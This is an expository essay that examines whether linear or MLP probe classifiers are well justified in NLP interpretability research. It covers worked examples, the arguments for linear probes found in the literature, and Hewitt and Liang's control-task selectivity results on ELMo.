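# Is the Choice of Probe Classifier in NLP Interpretability Well Founded?

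## Probes and the classifier inside them

In natural language processing (NLP), a probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the internal activations of a language model. Researchers use it to test whether those activations hold information about a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, a verb's tense or a sentence's grammaticality. The language model itself does not change. If the probe predicts the property well on text outside its training data, the researcher infers that the activations hold that information. The strength of that inference depends on the classifier. Researchers have used everything from a single weighted sum to networks with about a million weights, and *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found little consensus on how to design a probe.

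### The procedure

A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes one vector per token (a word or part of a word), combines it with information from the surrounding text, and outputs a new vector. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. BERT Base, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has 32. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, so researchers have to find out indirectly what information they encode.

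Part-of-speech tagging is the usual first example. The word "walk" is a noun in "a long walk" and a verb in "they walk home", and a tagger must label each occurrence correctly. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated by hand with a set of 45 tags, supplies the correct labels. The researcher runs every sentence through the model and saves the vector at each word, then trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the word's human-assigned tag from that vector alone. The model is frozen, so training adjusts only the probe's weights.

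Hewitt and Liang did this with 39,832 training sentences and ELMo, a language model from 2018. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied the same method to 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, to probe for each word's inflection (plural, past tense) and dictionary form. Researchers also have to choose which vector to give the probe. When a model split a word into pieces, Li and Subramani kept the vector of the last piece. For properties of whole sentences, the probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reads the vector at the final token, usually a punctuation mark, from one layer or from all layers joined end to end. Researchers still probe for part of speech too. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) covers yes-or-no probes for each word class at every layer of a model, after a sparse autoencoder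 (a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of many) has recoded the activations. Scores stayed roughly level across layers and dipped slightly in the last few.

The method is about a decade old. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from word embeddings in seven languages. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector whatever its context, so they cannot distinguish the present "put" from the past "put". Köhn therefore compared each score with an approximate ceiling, the accuracy of giving every word its most frequent class, and with a floor, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class overall. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2022 review of the method, names Köhn's study and one by Gupta and colleagues from the same year as perhaps the first of the kind. In 2016, Shi,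 Padhi and Knight probed the hidden states of a translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned without being taught any. Between 2016 and 2018, the groups of Ettinger, Adi and Conneau gave the framework a more stable form by probing sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences. Neuroscientists already had a similar practice of training classifiers to decode a stimulus from recorded brain activity, as Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

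### What the score depends on

Belinkov's notation makes the moving parts visible. A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is the representation of *x* at layer *l*. A probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a guess about a property *z*. The model learned from an original dataset D_O. The probe learns from, and faces its test on, a probing dataset D_P, which pairs inputs with their true values of *z*. The number that appears in the paper is then

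PERF(*g*, *f*, D_O, D_P),

and a change in any of the four can move it. Swap the model, and Köhn's scores for GloVe, one of his six kinds of embedding, come out about ten percentage points below the others on average. More training on D_O matters too: when Li and Subramani probed saved checkpoints of two models, accuracy on dictionary forms was highest early in training and tended to decline afterwards. As for the probing data, their probes recovered inflection with over 90% accuracy at most depths in English and four other languages, but with 80 to 90% in Turkish.

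The labels in D_P depend on how *z* is defined, and that definition can determine the probe's result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a model trained on game records from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move.

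The remaining argument, *g*, is the probe, an instrument that the researcher is free to replace with another. The other arguments describe what the researcher is studying or the question they are asking about it.

### Linear and MLP probes

Write *h* for the representation *f*ₗ(*x*). A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities:

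p(*z* | *h*) = softmax(*Ah* + *c*)

Here *A* is a matrix of weights with one row per label, *c* holds the constants, and softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total, so that the outputs sum to one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still uses the same definition. For a yes-or-no property, a single score *s* = *w*·*h* + *c* is enough. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns that score into a probability, and the classifier predicts yes when the probability exceeds 0.5 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). This happens exactly when *s* is positive, so the border between yes and no is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more.

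An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

p(*z* | *h*) = softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *c*₁) + *c*₂)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which allows the border to bend. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. The hidden layer also makes the probe much bigger. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe, with 1,000 hidden units, has over a million. Li and Subramani limited theirs to 64 hidden units.

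A probe family is the set of functions that a probe can compute as its weights vary. Training picks one of these functions, usually by minimizing cross-entropy on a training set. Cross-entropy is the average, over examples, of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. An example contributes 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is one half, and 2 bits if it is one quarter. A probe that spreads probability evenly over 45 tags has a cross-entropy of about 5.5 bits. Papers more often report accuracy, the share of examples on which the top-scoring label is correct. Accuracy ignores confidence, so a correct label given 51% probability counts as much as one given 99%. Both measures should be computed on a test set of examples not used in training, because a large probe can memorize its training examples.

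Regularization keeps a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* adds α‖*w*‖², a penalty that grows with the squared size of the weights, to the cross-entropy loss and chooses α using a separate development set. Hewitt and Liang also tried a weight penalty, along with smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences, early stopping, and dropout, which switches off random inputs during training. Linear probes also differ in the loss they minimize. Li and Subramani use ridge regression instead of minimizing cross-entropy. It fits the labels, coded as zeros and ones, by least squares with a penalty on the weights, and it has an exact solution that needs no step-by-step training.

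Hewitt and Liang report nearly the same accuracy for part-of-speech tagging with ELMo whether the probe is linear (97.2%) or an MLP (97.3%). The gap is wider when the probe must find the word on which each word grammatically depends. On that task, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of the linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and an MLP probe scored 92.3%. The extra 3.3 points may come from information in ELMo that the bilinear probe could not extract, or from the MLP probe learning the task itself. This ambiguity led Hewitt and Liang to devise control tasks with random labels.

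### An example small enough to solve

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, (*a*, *b*), each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The property is whether *a* and *b* have the same sign. If *a* encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and *b* encodes the same for its verb, the property is grammatical agreement.

A linear probe computes *s* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*. For each of the four possible inputs, define the margin as *s* when the signs match and −*s* when they differ, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The four margins are

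*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c*,  −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c*,  −*w*₁ + *w*₂ − *c*,  *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *c*,

and they add up to zero whatever the weights. They cannot all be positive, so no straight line sorts all four points. Cross-entropy fares worse. A margin *m* costs log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) bits, and because that curve bends upward, the average cost of the four margins is at least the cost of their average. Their average is zero, which costs log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The best linear probe therefore sets every weight to zero and answers "50%" each time, exactly as a constant guess would. Least squares leads to the same place: in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019), linear regression on this problem returns the constant 0.5.

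Yet a straight line can get three of the four points right. The table follows the line *a* + *b* − 1.

| *a* | *b* | Same sign? | Score *a* + *b* − 1 | Probability given to "same" | Cost in bits | Product *ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | 0.73 | 0.45 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −3 | 0.05 | 4.40 | +1 |

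This line has an accuracy of 75%, well above chance, but its cross-entropy is 1.44 bits, worse than a constant guess. Removing a few of the (−1, −1) cases from the training set makes logistic training settle on very nearly the same line with tiny weights, which gives 75% accuracy and a cross-entropy of about 1 bit on a balanced test set. Adding a few extra (−1, −1) cases instead flips the line, and accuracy drops to 25%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could report a partial success or a strange failure, and neither would have much to do with the representation.

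A probe that can multiply avoids this problem. With the score 5*ab*, it gets every answer right with a loss of about 0.01 bits, and the loss approaches zero as the factor 5 is increased. An MLP probe can also get every answer right without multiplying. Two hidden units, ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(−*a* − *b*), add up to 2 when the signs match and to 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives a score with the right sign. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem with its labels reversed. Minsky and Papert made it well known that linear classifiers cannot solve XOR, and *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) is a recent treatment.

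The linear probe's result suggests that the model has no information about agreement, although *a* and *b* together determine it. The product probe's perfect score suggests that the model represents agreement fully, but a model that stored *a* and *b* for unrelated reasons and never compared them would produce the same score, because the probe would do the comparison itself.

This is harder to judge with real activations, because they have far more than two dimensions, and a model that compares *a* with *b* can store the result in a third dimension. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in trained models. In that paper's toy network, a linear readout recovers both a feature and its XOR with another, though the XOR needs much larger weights, which ordinary regularization discourages. A linear probe may therefore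 succeed on a property like agreement in a real model, and how easily it does so depends partly on the penalty α.

### Four claims behind one score

"The model has the property" can mean several things, which is part of the difficulty. Belinkov found that some researchers took a good score as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, its "readability" or the "extractability" of a property, often without defining these terms. Researchers have interpreted low scores just as freely. Hupkes and colleagues, whom Belinkov quotes, held that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues made a similar inference about sentence embeddings, but added that the property might be present in a form that has no practical use. For linear probes, the same-sign example is a counterexample to the inference without that caveat.

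The weakest claim is that the property is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, predicts it from the representation better than anyone could without the representation. Mutual information measures presence in this sense, and in the example it is as high as it can be. A claim that the property is easy to extract is about what a limited predictor can do, such as a linear function or a probe trained on few examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that a representation may carry a great deal of information about a property in a highly nonlinear form while linear predictors can use little of it.

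A researcher may also claim that the model stores the property in a certain form, such as a direction in activation space. In the example, *a* and *b* each have their own direction, while agreement has none. A good score is not enough to support a claim about form, because a straight line can separate two classes in many arrangements of points.

The last of the four claims is that the model uses the property in producing its output. Lee and colleagues separate this claim from the other three by distinguishing how a representation forms (the path from input to activations) from how the model uses it (the path from activations to output). A probe covers only the first path, because it is trained on *f*ₗ(*x*) and *z* and never receives the model's output. Two models with identical activations at layer *l* would therefore get identical probe scores, even if one of them did not use agreement in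 any later layer.

A probe family that suits one of these claims may be wrong for another. In the example, the multiplying probe is good at detecting whether information is present but poor at showing what the model has already computed, and the reverse is true of the linear probe. The two researchers could each run the experiment correctly and still draw opposite conclusions about the same two numbers. What justifies a researcher's choice of probe family?

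## The usual reasons for choosing a linear probe

Researchers have not agreed on whether probes should be linear. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang noted "little consensus on how to design probes." By then, MLP probes were at least as popular as the linear probes used in early papers. Researchers who preferred linear probes wanted to find information that is easy to access, while those who preferred MLPs argued that a model might encode a useful property nonlinearly.

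Papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that researchers sometimes, but not always, pick a linear probe out of habit. The papers described here are examples, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

### How recent papers explain the choice

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained probes to predict the marks that human raters gave to student essays. They describe a probe as "a simple, linear model", so linearity is part of their definition. They chose it because they hope that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. But that is a claim about the form of the representations, which a researcher would normally want to test.

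Chi and colleagues also trained MLP probes on three of their models. The linear probes scored higher on all three, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models encode essay traits linearly. That inference is weak because an MLP probe can imitate any linear probe. Two hidden units are enough to pass a number through unchanged: ReLU(*u*) − ReLU(−*u*) = *u*. If the MLP still scores lower, training has found a function that carries over less well to new essays. The test essays here always responded to a writing prompt that did not appear in the training set, so a flexible probe could easily learn patterns that did not carry over.

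Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models a text in which the viewer turns left or right several times, and probed for the direction the viewer now faces. They offer a theoretical and an empirical reason for using linear probes. In theory, linear probes "impose a minimal inductive bias", while a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own. In preliminary runs, MLP probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. With MLP probes, a model trained on images as well as text still scored higher than a text-only model, and its scores still rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

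The phrase "minimal inductive bias" is puzzling. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner favor some functions over others, and a linear probe has a strong one because it rules out every curved boundary. Yang and colleagues probably mean that a linear probe has low capacity. Low capacity makes the probe less likely to compute the property itself, but the strong bias can make it miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly.

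Other papers justify the choice in a sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for the view that linear probes are too simple to "learn the task themselves". *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses linear probes "for efficiency and interpretability", and also reports results for MLP probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, sets the standard that researchers should use the least expressive probe unless they can justify a more complex one.

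The main probe in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) is an MLP with three hidden layers, and linear probes serve only as baselines. The three linear probes are logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, and a probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. All three draw a flat boundary but can place it differently, so a researcher who decides to use a linear probe still has to choose which kind.

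The charge that researchers take the linear probe for granted is therefore only partly fair. These papers give reasons for using it, and most also compare linear probes with nonlinear ones. But the reasons are brief and rest on premises taken from earlier work. Four arguments underlie these reasons.

### The last layer is linear

The oldest argument comes from computer vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied networks that sort images into classes. At each layer they trained a linear classifier to predict the same classes that the network itself was learning to predict. They wanted to resolve an apparent contradiction. If *X* is the class, *Y* an early layer and *Z* a later layer computed from *Y* alone, the data processing inequality gives

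I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*),

where I is mutual information. Later layers can therefore never hold more information about the class than earlier ones, and yet they are more useful for classifying. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last probed layer, with only one small rise on the way. Alain and Bengio concluded that the network changes the form of the information, so that a linear classifier can use it at the end.

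Alain and Bengio argued that the probe should be linear because the network's last step is a linear map followed by a softmax. Training therefore pushes the last representation toward linear separability, and they wanted to measure how close each earlier layer had come to it. The argument is sound for their own question, because the probe has the same form as the network's last step and predicts the same labels. Their practical reason was that training a linear probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training a multi-layer probe is not convex, and they called such probes "premature".

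The argument needs further premises before it applies to a part-of-speech probe at a middle layer of a language model. A language model's last linear map produces a score for each possible next token, so training pushes the last layer to make next tokens linearly separable. The argument doesn't guarantee the same for nouns and verbs. Training puts even less pressure on earlier layers to make classes linearly separable, because the attention and MLP components of later layers process their vectors nonlinearly. Alain and Bengio themselves wrote that any linear separability in the intermediate layers "happens only as a by-product". *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) restates the argument as an "intuition" that applies particularly to final-layer embeddings.

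In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one word at a time, on spelled-out arithmetic with brackets. They then tested whether it kept a running total or worked out each bracket separately. A linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. Hupkes and colleagues thought a linear probe was reasonable here because the hidden layer they probed connects directly to the output layer. They did not extend this reasoning to the network's gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps. The network uses the gates' values only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step, so a probe for gates should probably handle nonlinearities.

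There is some evidence that middle layers resemble the last one. The logit lens technique applies the model's final linear map to an earlier layer, and the result often already looks like a prediction of the next token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) counts this among many successes of linear readouts, but calls such results largely descriptive because they do not explain why a deep nonlinear model should be linearly decodable. The paper looks for the explanation in constraints that the architecture imposes. If the paper is right, the case for linear probes rests on the architecture as a whole rather than on the last layer alone.

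### A simple probe cannot solve the task itself

If a probe can learn a task from its labels, a good score may reflect the probe more than the representation. A linear probe is too weak to learn the task, so a good score reflects the representation. This is the argument in the chain-of-thought paper, and Hupkes and colleagues had the same idea when they wrote that a probe should "merely read out" what is there.

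The first premise holds. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its whole input. But their paper is weak support for the second premise, because they found that linear probes also have "a significant capacity for memorization", though less than MLP probes. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning and attributes this capacity partly to the high dimension of the representations. It also notes that a probe's result is sensitive to regularization, the optimizer, early stopping and the split between training and test data, so linearity alone does not determine how much a probe can learn.

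A linear probe can also compute something that the model never computed. For example, the two-number representation from the previous section uses +1 for plural and −1 for singular. A linear probe can tell whether at least one of subject and verb is plural from the sign of *a* + *b* + 1, which is positive in the three cases where this is true and negative when both are singular. The representation holds only *a* and *b*, so the probe combines them itself, as the multiplying probe did for agreement.

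A linear probe can also score well on a model that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits. The random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

We can still draw the weaker conclusion that, when two probes reach the same score, the one from the simpler family gives better evidence that the representation already had the property in a convenient form. But when a probe fails to detect the property, the failure is better evidence of absence if the probe is powerful and well trained than if it is linear.

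### Simple probes find what the model uses

Some researchers go further and believe that a linear probe reveals the features a model relies on. They reason that later parts of a model can use only the information they can extract, and that these parts extract it in simple ways, so the model uses whatever a simple probe finds.

Belinkov traces this view to Hupkes and colleagues, who warned that a complex probe might infer features "not actually used by the network". But their warning is about gates, and it comes directly after their suggestion that gates call for a more complex probe. They saw a risk in either choice, since a linear probe could miss what the network uses in the gates and a complex one could find features it does not use.

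Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because later layers may ignore a property that they can extract. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, accept that simpler probes may be more likely to identify causally relevant features, but add that this "has not been shown systematically". The early evidence that Belinkov reviews is mixed. Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to make predictions consistent with the properties that are easier to extract. Tamkin and colleagues found a mismatch between the features that probe well and those that matter when a model is fine-tuned. To settle the question for a given model, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output.

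### Complex probes show the same trends anyway

Researchers often care less about a probe's score than about how scores compare across layers or models. If linear and MLP probes rank the layers and models in the same order, the linear probe is enough, and it is simpler and takes less compute. Yang and colleagues reason this way.

But the same premise supports MLP probes equally well. Hewitt and Liang list, among the arguments for MLP probes, that they tend to show the same trends as simpler ones, so using them does no harm. If the two kinds of probe always agreed, the choice would not matter, and their agreement would be no reason to prefer either.

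Whether linear and nonlinear probes agree is an empirical question, and Belinkov calls the early reports of agreement "somewhat anecdotal". Recent results vary by task. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probes frozen models for representations of misconceptions. Its MLP probe scored below the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons and never beat it by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper cautions that this does not rule out nonlinear structure, because one dataset has only 565 examples and a larger probe may have overfitted.

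*LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports a case where the choice of probe matters. Its probes predict whether a model will solve a problem before the model writes anything. In most settings, the linear and MLP probes were about equally good. But when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, the linear probe scored only 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the MLP probe scored 0.76. A researcher with only the linear probe would have concluded that most of the signal had gone. When the target was the model's success rate instead of a yes-or-no label, however, the MLP probes deteriorated more than the linear ones. So agreement between the probes on one target is poor evidence that they will agree on another, even within the same model.

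### The case against a linear default

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings. They gave each task 100,000 training sentences so that they could train large multi-layer classifiers "in case the relevant properties are non-linearly encoded".

One result from Conneau and colleagues suggests that even an MLP can be too weak. The probe had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. It was right only 17.5% of the time on vectors from a trained autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then reproduces the sentence from it. When the encoder had the same architecture but random weights, the probe was right 88.8% of the time. The trained autoencoder's vectors ought to preserve the words, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stores them in a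 complex way that the MLP could not easily decode.

Saphra and Lopez (2018) argue in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* that a failed linear probe does not show that the model fails to encode a property, because training does not shape most intermediate representations for linear extraction of the property a researcher is looking for. In their example, a recurrent layer uses the surrounding context to interpret a word embedding. A probe given only the embedding may therefore fail where the model succeeds.

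They do not recommend bigger probes either. A complex probe's score depends on its architecture, so in their view it is neither a clean measure of information nor evidence about structure. They propose training a separate network, built like the language model, to predict the property directly, and then comparing the two networks' activations. Their method, SVCCA, first discards the dimensions that contribute least to the variance, keeping 99% of it. It then finds weighted sums of each network's activations that correlate as strongly as possible with each other. This revealed changes during training that barely showed up with a nonlinear probe. Because weighted sums are linear, the method still assumes a linear relationship, but between the two networks' activations rather than between activations and labels.

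Some of the best evidence that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present comes from researchers who chose a linear probe. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) ran linear probes on seventeen tasks to learn what a simple model can "easily" extract. Where the probes did badly, they considered whether the representation lacked the information or the probe lacked the capacity to extract it. To find out, they tried larger probes on ELMo, the 2018 model from the previous section.

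| Probe on ELMo | Finding grammatical errors | Naming the phrase three levels above a word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| MLP, 1,024 hidden units | 47.5 | 78.8 |
| Recurrent layer, then linear | 48.9 | 85.0 |

Scores are out of 100. The MLP and the recurrent probe have nearly the same number of parameters, but the recurrent probe also reads other words in the sentence. This extra context helped little with grammatical errors, so a probe that read one vector at a time could already recover most of what either did. Context helped much more with the phrase labels. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from information in ELMo's vectors and how much from what the larger probes learned from the labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a similar case from 2021, in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable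 linear probes in several languages.

Someone who prefers linear probes can accept all of this. A linear probe that fails still shows that the property is not linearly decodable, at least with that training set and weight penalty. It is a mistake, however, to report the failure as evidence that the model does not encode the property at all.

### Matching the probe to the research goal

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the dispute has no general answer because the right expressivity depends on what the researcher wants to find out. They draw on neuroscience, where the problem was already known as "decoding from the retina". Everything the brain learns about an object by sight passes through the retina, so a powerful enough decoder could identify the object from retinal activity alone, but that would not mean that the retina recognizes objects. Similarly, the data processing inequality implies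 that an unlimited probe can decode from an earlier layer of a language model whatever it can decode from a later one, so it cannot show which layer computes a given property.

They also distinguish two directions of probing. The usual probe is a decoder, which predicts the property from the activations. An encoder predicts the activations from the property, and so measures how much of their variation the property explains. They then go through five goals with these two choices in mind.

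**Testing whether a property is predictable.** Some researchers only want to know whether any function of the activations predicts a property, such as whether a brain scan predicts a clinical disorder. They should use an unrestricted decoder. Detecting factual errors has much the same aim, so an MLP with three hidden layers is a natural candidate for the detector.

**Comparing feature sets.** Ivanova and colleagues prefer an encoder for testing whether a layer reflects the sounds of words or their syntax, since a decoder might recover both equally well. The encoder may be as expressive as the researcher likes, but a richer set of features will usually fit better whatever the layer does. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly fit better than a list of syntactic labels, but it would explain very little.

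When a probe is used to guide an intervention, it finds a pattern of activity that correlates with a property, and the researcher then removes or alters that pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes. In theory, any kind of probe will do, because the evidence comes from the intervention. Even a clear effect doesn't show how or where the model uses the property. For example, deleting part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm the model even if the model only processes that information several layers later.

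A probe meant to determine whether a property is usable should imitate whatever uses the activations next. Many neuroscientists restrict their decoders to linear functions for this reason. Ivanova and colleagues consider that a reasonable approximation in many cases, but note that neurons' dendrites often compute nonlinearly and that most transformations between the layers of a language model are nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore underestimate what the next layer is able to use.

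When the goal is to discover structure, the form of the probe is the hypothesis. A linear probe tests whether the classes are linearly separable, and the simpler the form that works, the more interesting the finding. Alain and Bengio's study has this goal, so its linear probes need no further defense.

This explains why Conneau's group and Liu's could reasonably choose different probes. Conneau's group wanted to detect properties in whatever form they took, while Liu's wanted to find what was easy to extract. But the scheme is less helpful in practice than it looks. No one can train a probe of unlimited expressiveness on a limited dataset, and the misconception study shows that a more expressive probe can predict worse than a less expressive one. When the goal is to measure usability, the advice to imitate whatever reads the representation next doesn't specify which family of functions would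 do that.

It also requires researchers to state their goal, which the word "encode" lets them avoid. Yang and colleagues ask to what extent a layer encodes the direction the viewer faces. If they mean whether anything could predict the direction from that layer, the MLP probe's higher accuracy is the better answer. If they mean whether the model has already computed the direction in a form that later layers can use, the MLP probe may have computed part of it itself, and the linear probe's accuracy is the right measure only if those layers read linearly.

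## Probe capacity and the control-task test

A probe can do well on a test set by learning grammar from its training labels rather than finding it in the vectors. Suppose the vector for "walk" reveals which word it is but nothing about its grammar. The probe can still learn from the labels that "walk" is usually a verb and "table" usually a noun. Testing the probe on held-out sentences would not reveal this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences and the probe would tag most of them correctly.

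Zhang and Bowman found in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) that a tagger that only memorizes each word's most frequent training tag is right for 89.9% of the words in the Penn Treebank test set. Memorization therefore cannot fully explain a score of 97%, but it could explain much of it, and it could easily explain a small difference between two probes.

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe can learn from its labels. They trained the same kind of probe on a second task, whose answers the language model could not have learned.

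### Building a control task

They call this second task a control task, and it has two properties, structure and randomness. Structure means that a word has the same label every time it occurs. Randomness means that each word's label is drawn independently at random.

For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher lists every distinct word in the corpus and draws one of the 45 tags at random for each. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data. They then relabeled the whole corpus, including the test sentences. If "walk" is assigned the preposition tag, it is labeled a preposition in both "a long walk" and "they walk home". A new probe is trained on the same vectors with these new labels. The vectors can help the probe only by identifying the word, so it has to memorize each word's tag. Its accuracy can therefore be at most the share of test words that also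 occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the others.

The dependency task needs a different construction, because its answers are the positions of words in a sentence. In "they walk home", both "they" and "home" depend on "walk", so the answer for each is position 2. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word one of three rules with equal probability, rather than a random position, because sentences differ in length. Under these rules, the answer is always the word's own position, always the position of the first word, or always the position of the last word. If "they" is assigned the last-word rule, its answer is 3 in "they walk home" and 10 in a sentence of ten words.

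Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task and badly on the random one. Hewitt and Liang argue that such a probe's score is better evidence about the representation, because the probe is poor at learning arbitrary labels.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo and reported accuracy on the Penn Treebank development set. Their default MLP probes had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity for each task. The simplest probe is linear for tags and bilinear for dependency edges.

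| Setting | Probe | Tags: real | Control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP, one layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP, two layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | Linear / bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
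| Dropout of 0.4 | MLP, one layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | MLP, two layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Chosen for selectivity | Linear / bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Chosen for selectivity | MLP, one layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Chosen for selectivity | MLP, two layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

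On part-of-speech tagging, the default MLP probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the default linear probe, but it is far better at learning random labels. Its higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores part of speech nonlinearly.

The best evidence that these MLPs are too large is that cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowers its score by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 on random ones. Most of the larger probe's capacity to memorize is evidently unnecessary for tagging. This comparison doesn't require the two tasks to be equally hard, because it measures the change in each score separately.

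The number of weights predicts this capacity poorly. The 10-unit MLP has about 10,700 weights, less than a quarter of the full linear probe's 46,000, yet it scores higher on the control task (80.6 against 71.2). The linear probe chosen for selectivity also passes its input through ten dimensions and has the same number of weights as the small MLP, but it has no ReLU and scores only 64.0. One sentence in the paper lists the small MLP with 45 units instead of 10. If 45 is correct, the small MLP is about the same size as the full linear probe but still scores higher on the control task.

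The results for dependency edges are less favorable to simple probes. The default bilinear probe has a selectivity of only 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but the table lists that figure for the bilinear probe with dropout.) The one-layer MLP learns the random rules slightly better than real grammar, but it is also more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's syntactic information, and that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP for this task and tune it for selectivity. The selectivity figures for tags and edges are not comparable, because memorizing one of three rules per word is easier than memorizing one of 45 tags.

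Several ways of restricting a probe worked, though only at certain settings. Small hidden layers helped on both tasks. Training on fewer sentences badly hurt accuracy on edges but helped with tags, presumably because the probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize thousands of words. The weight penalty helped most with edges. Early stopping made little difference for tags and some difference for edges.

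Dropout, the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably make MLPs more selective. Selectivity fell in three of the four MLP comparisons in the table. Dropout did help the simpler probes. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, more than twice what the hand-picked setting achieved, although the paper says its chosen settings beat dropout in every case.

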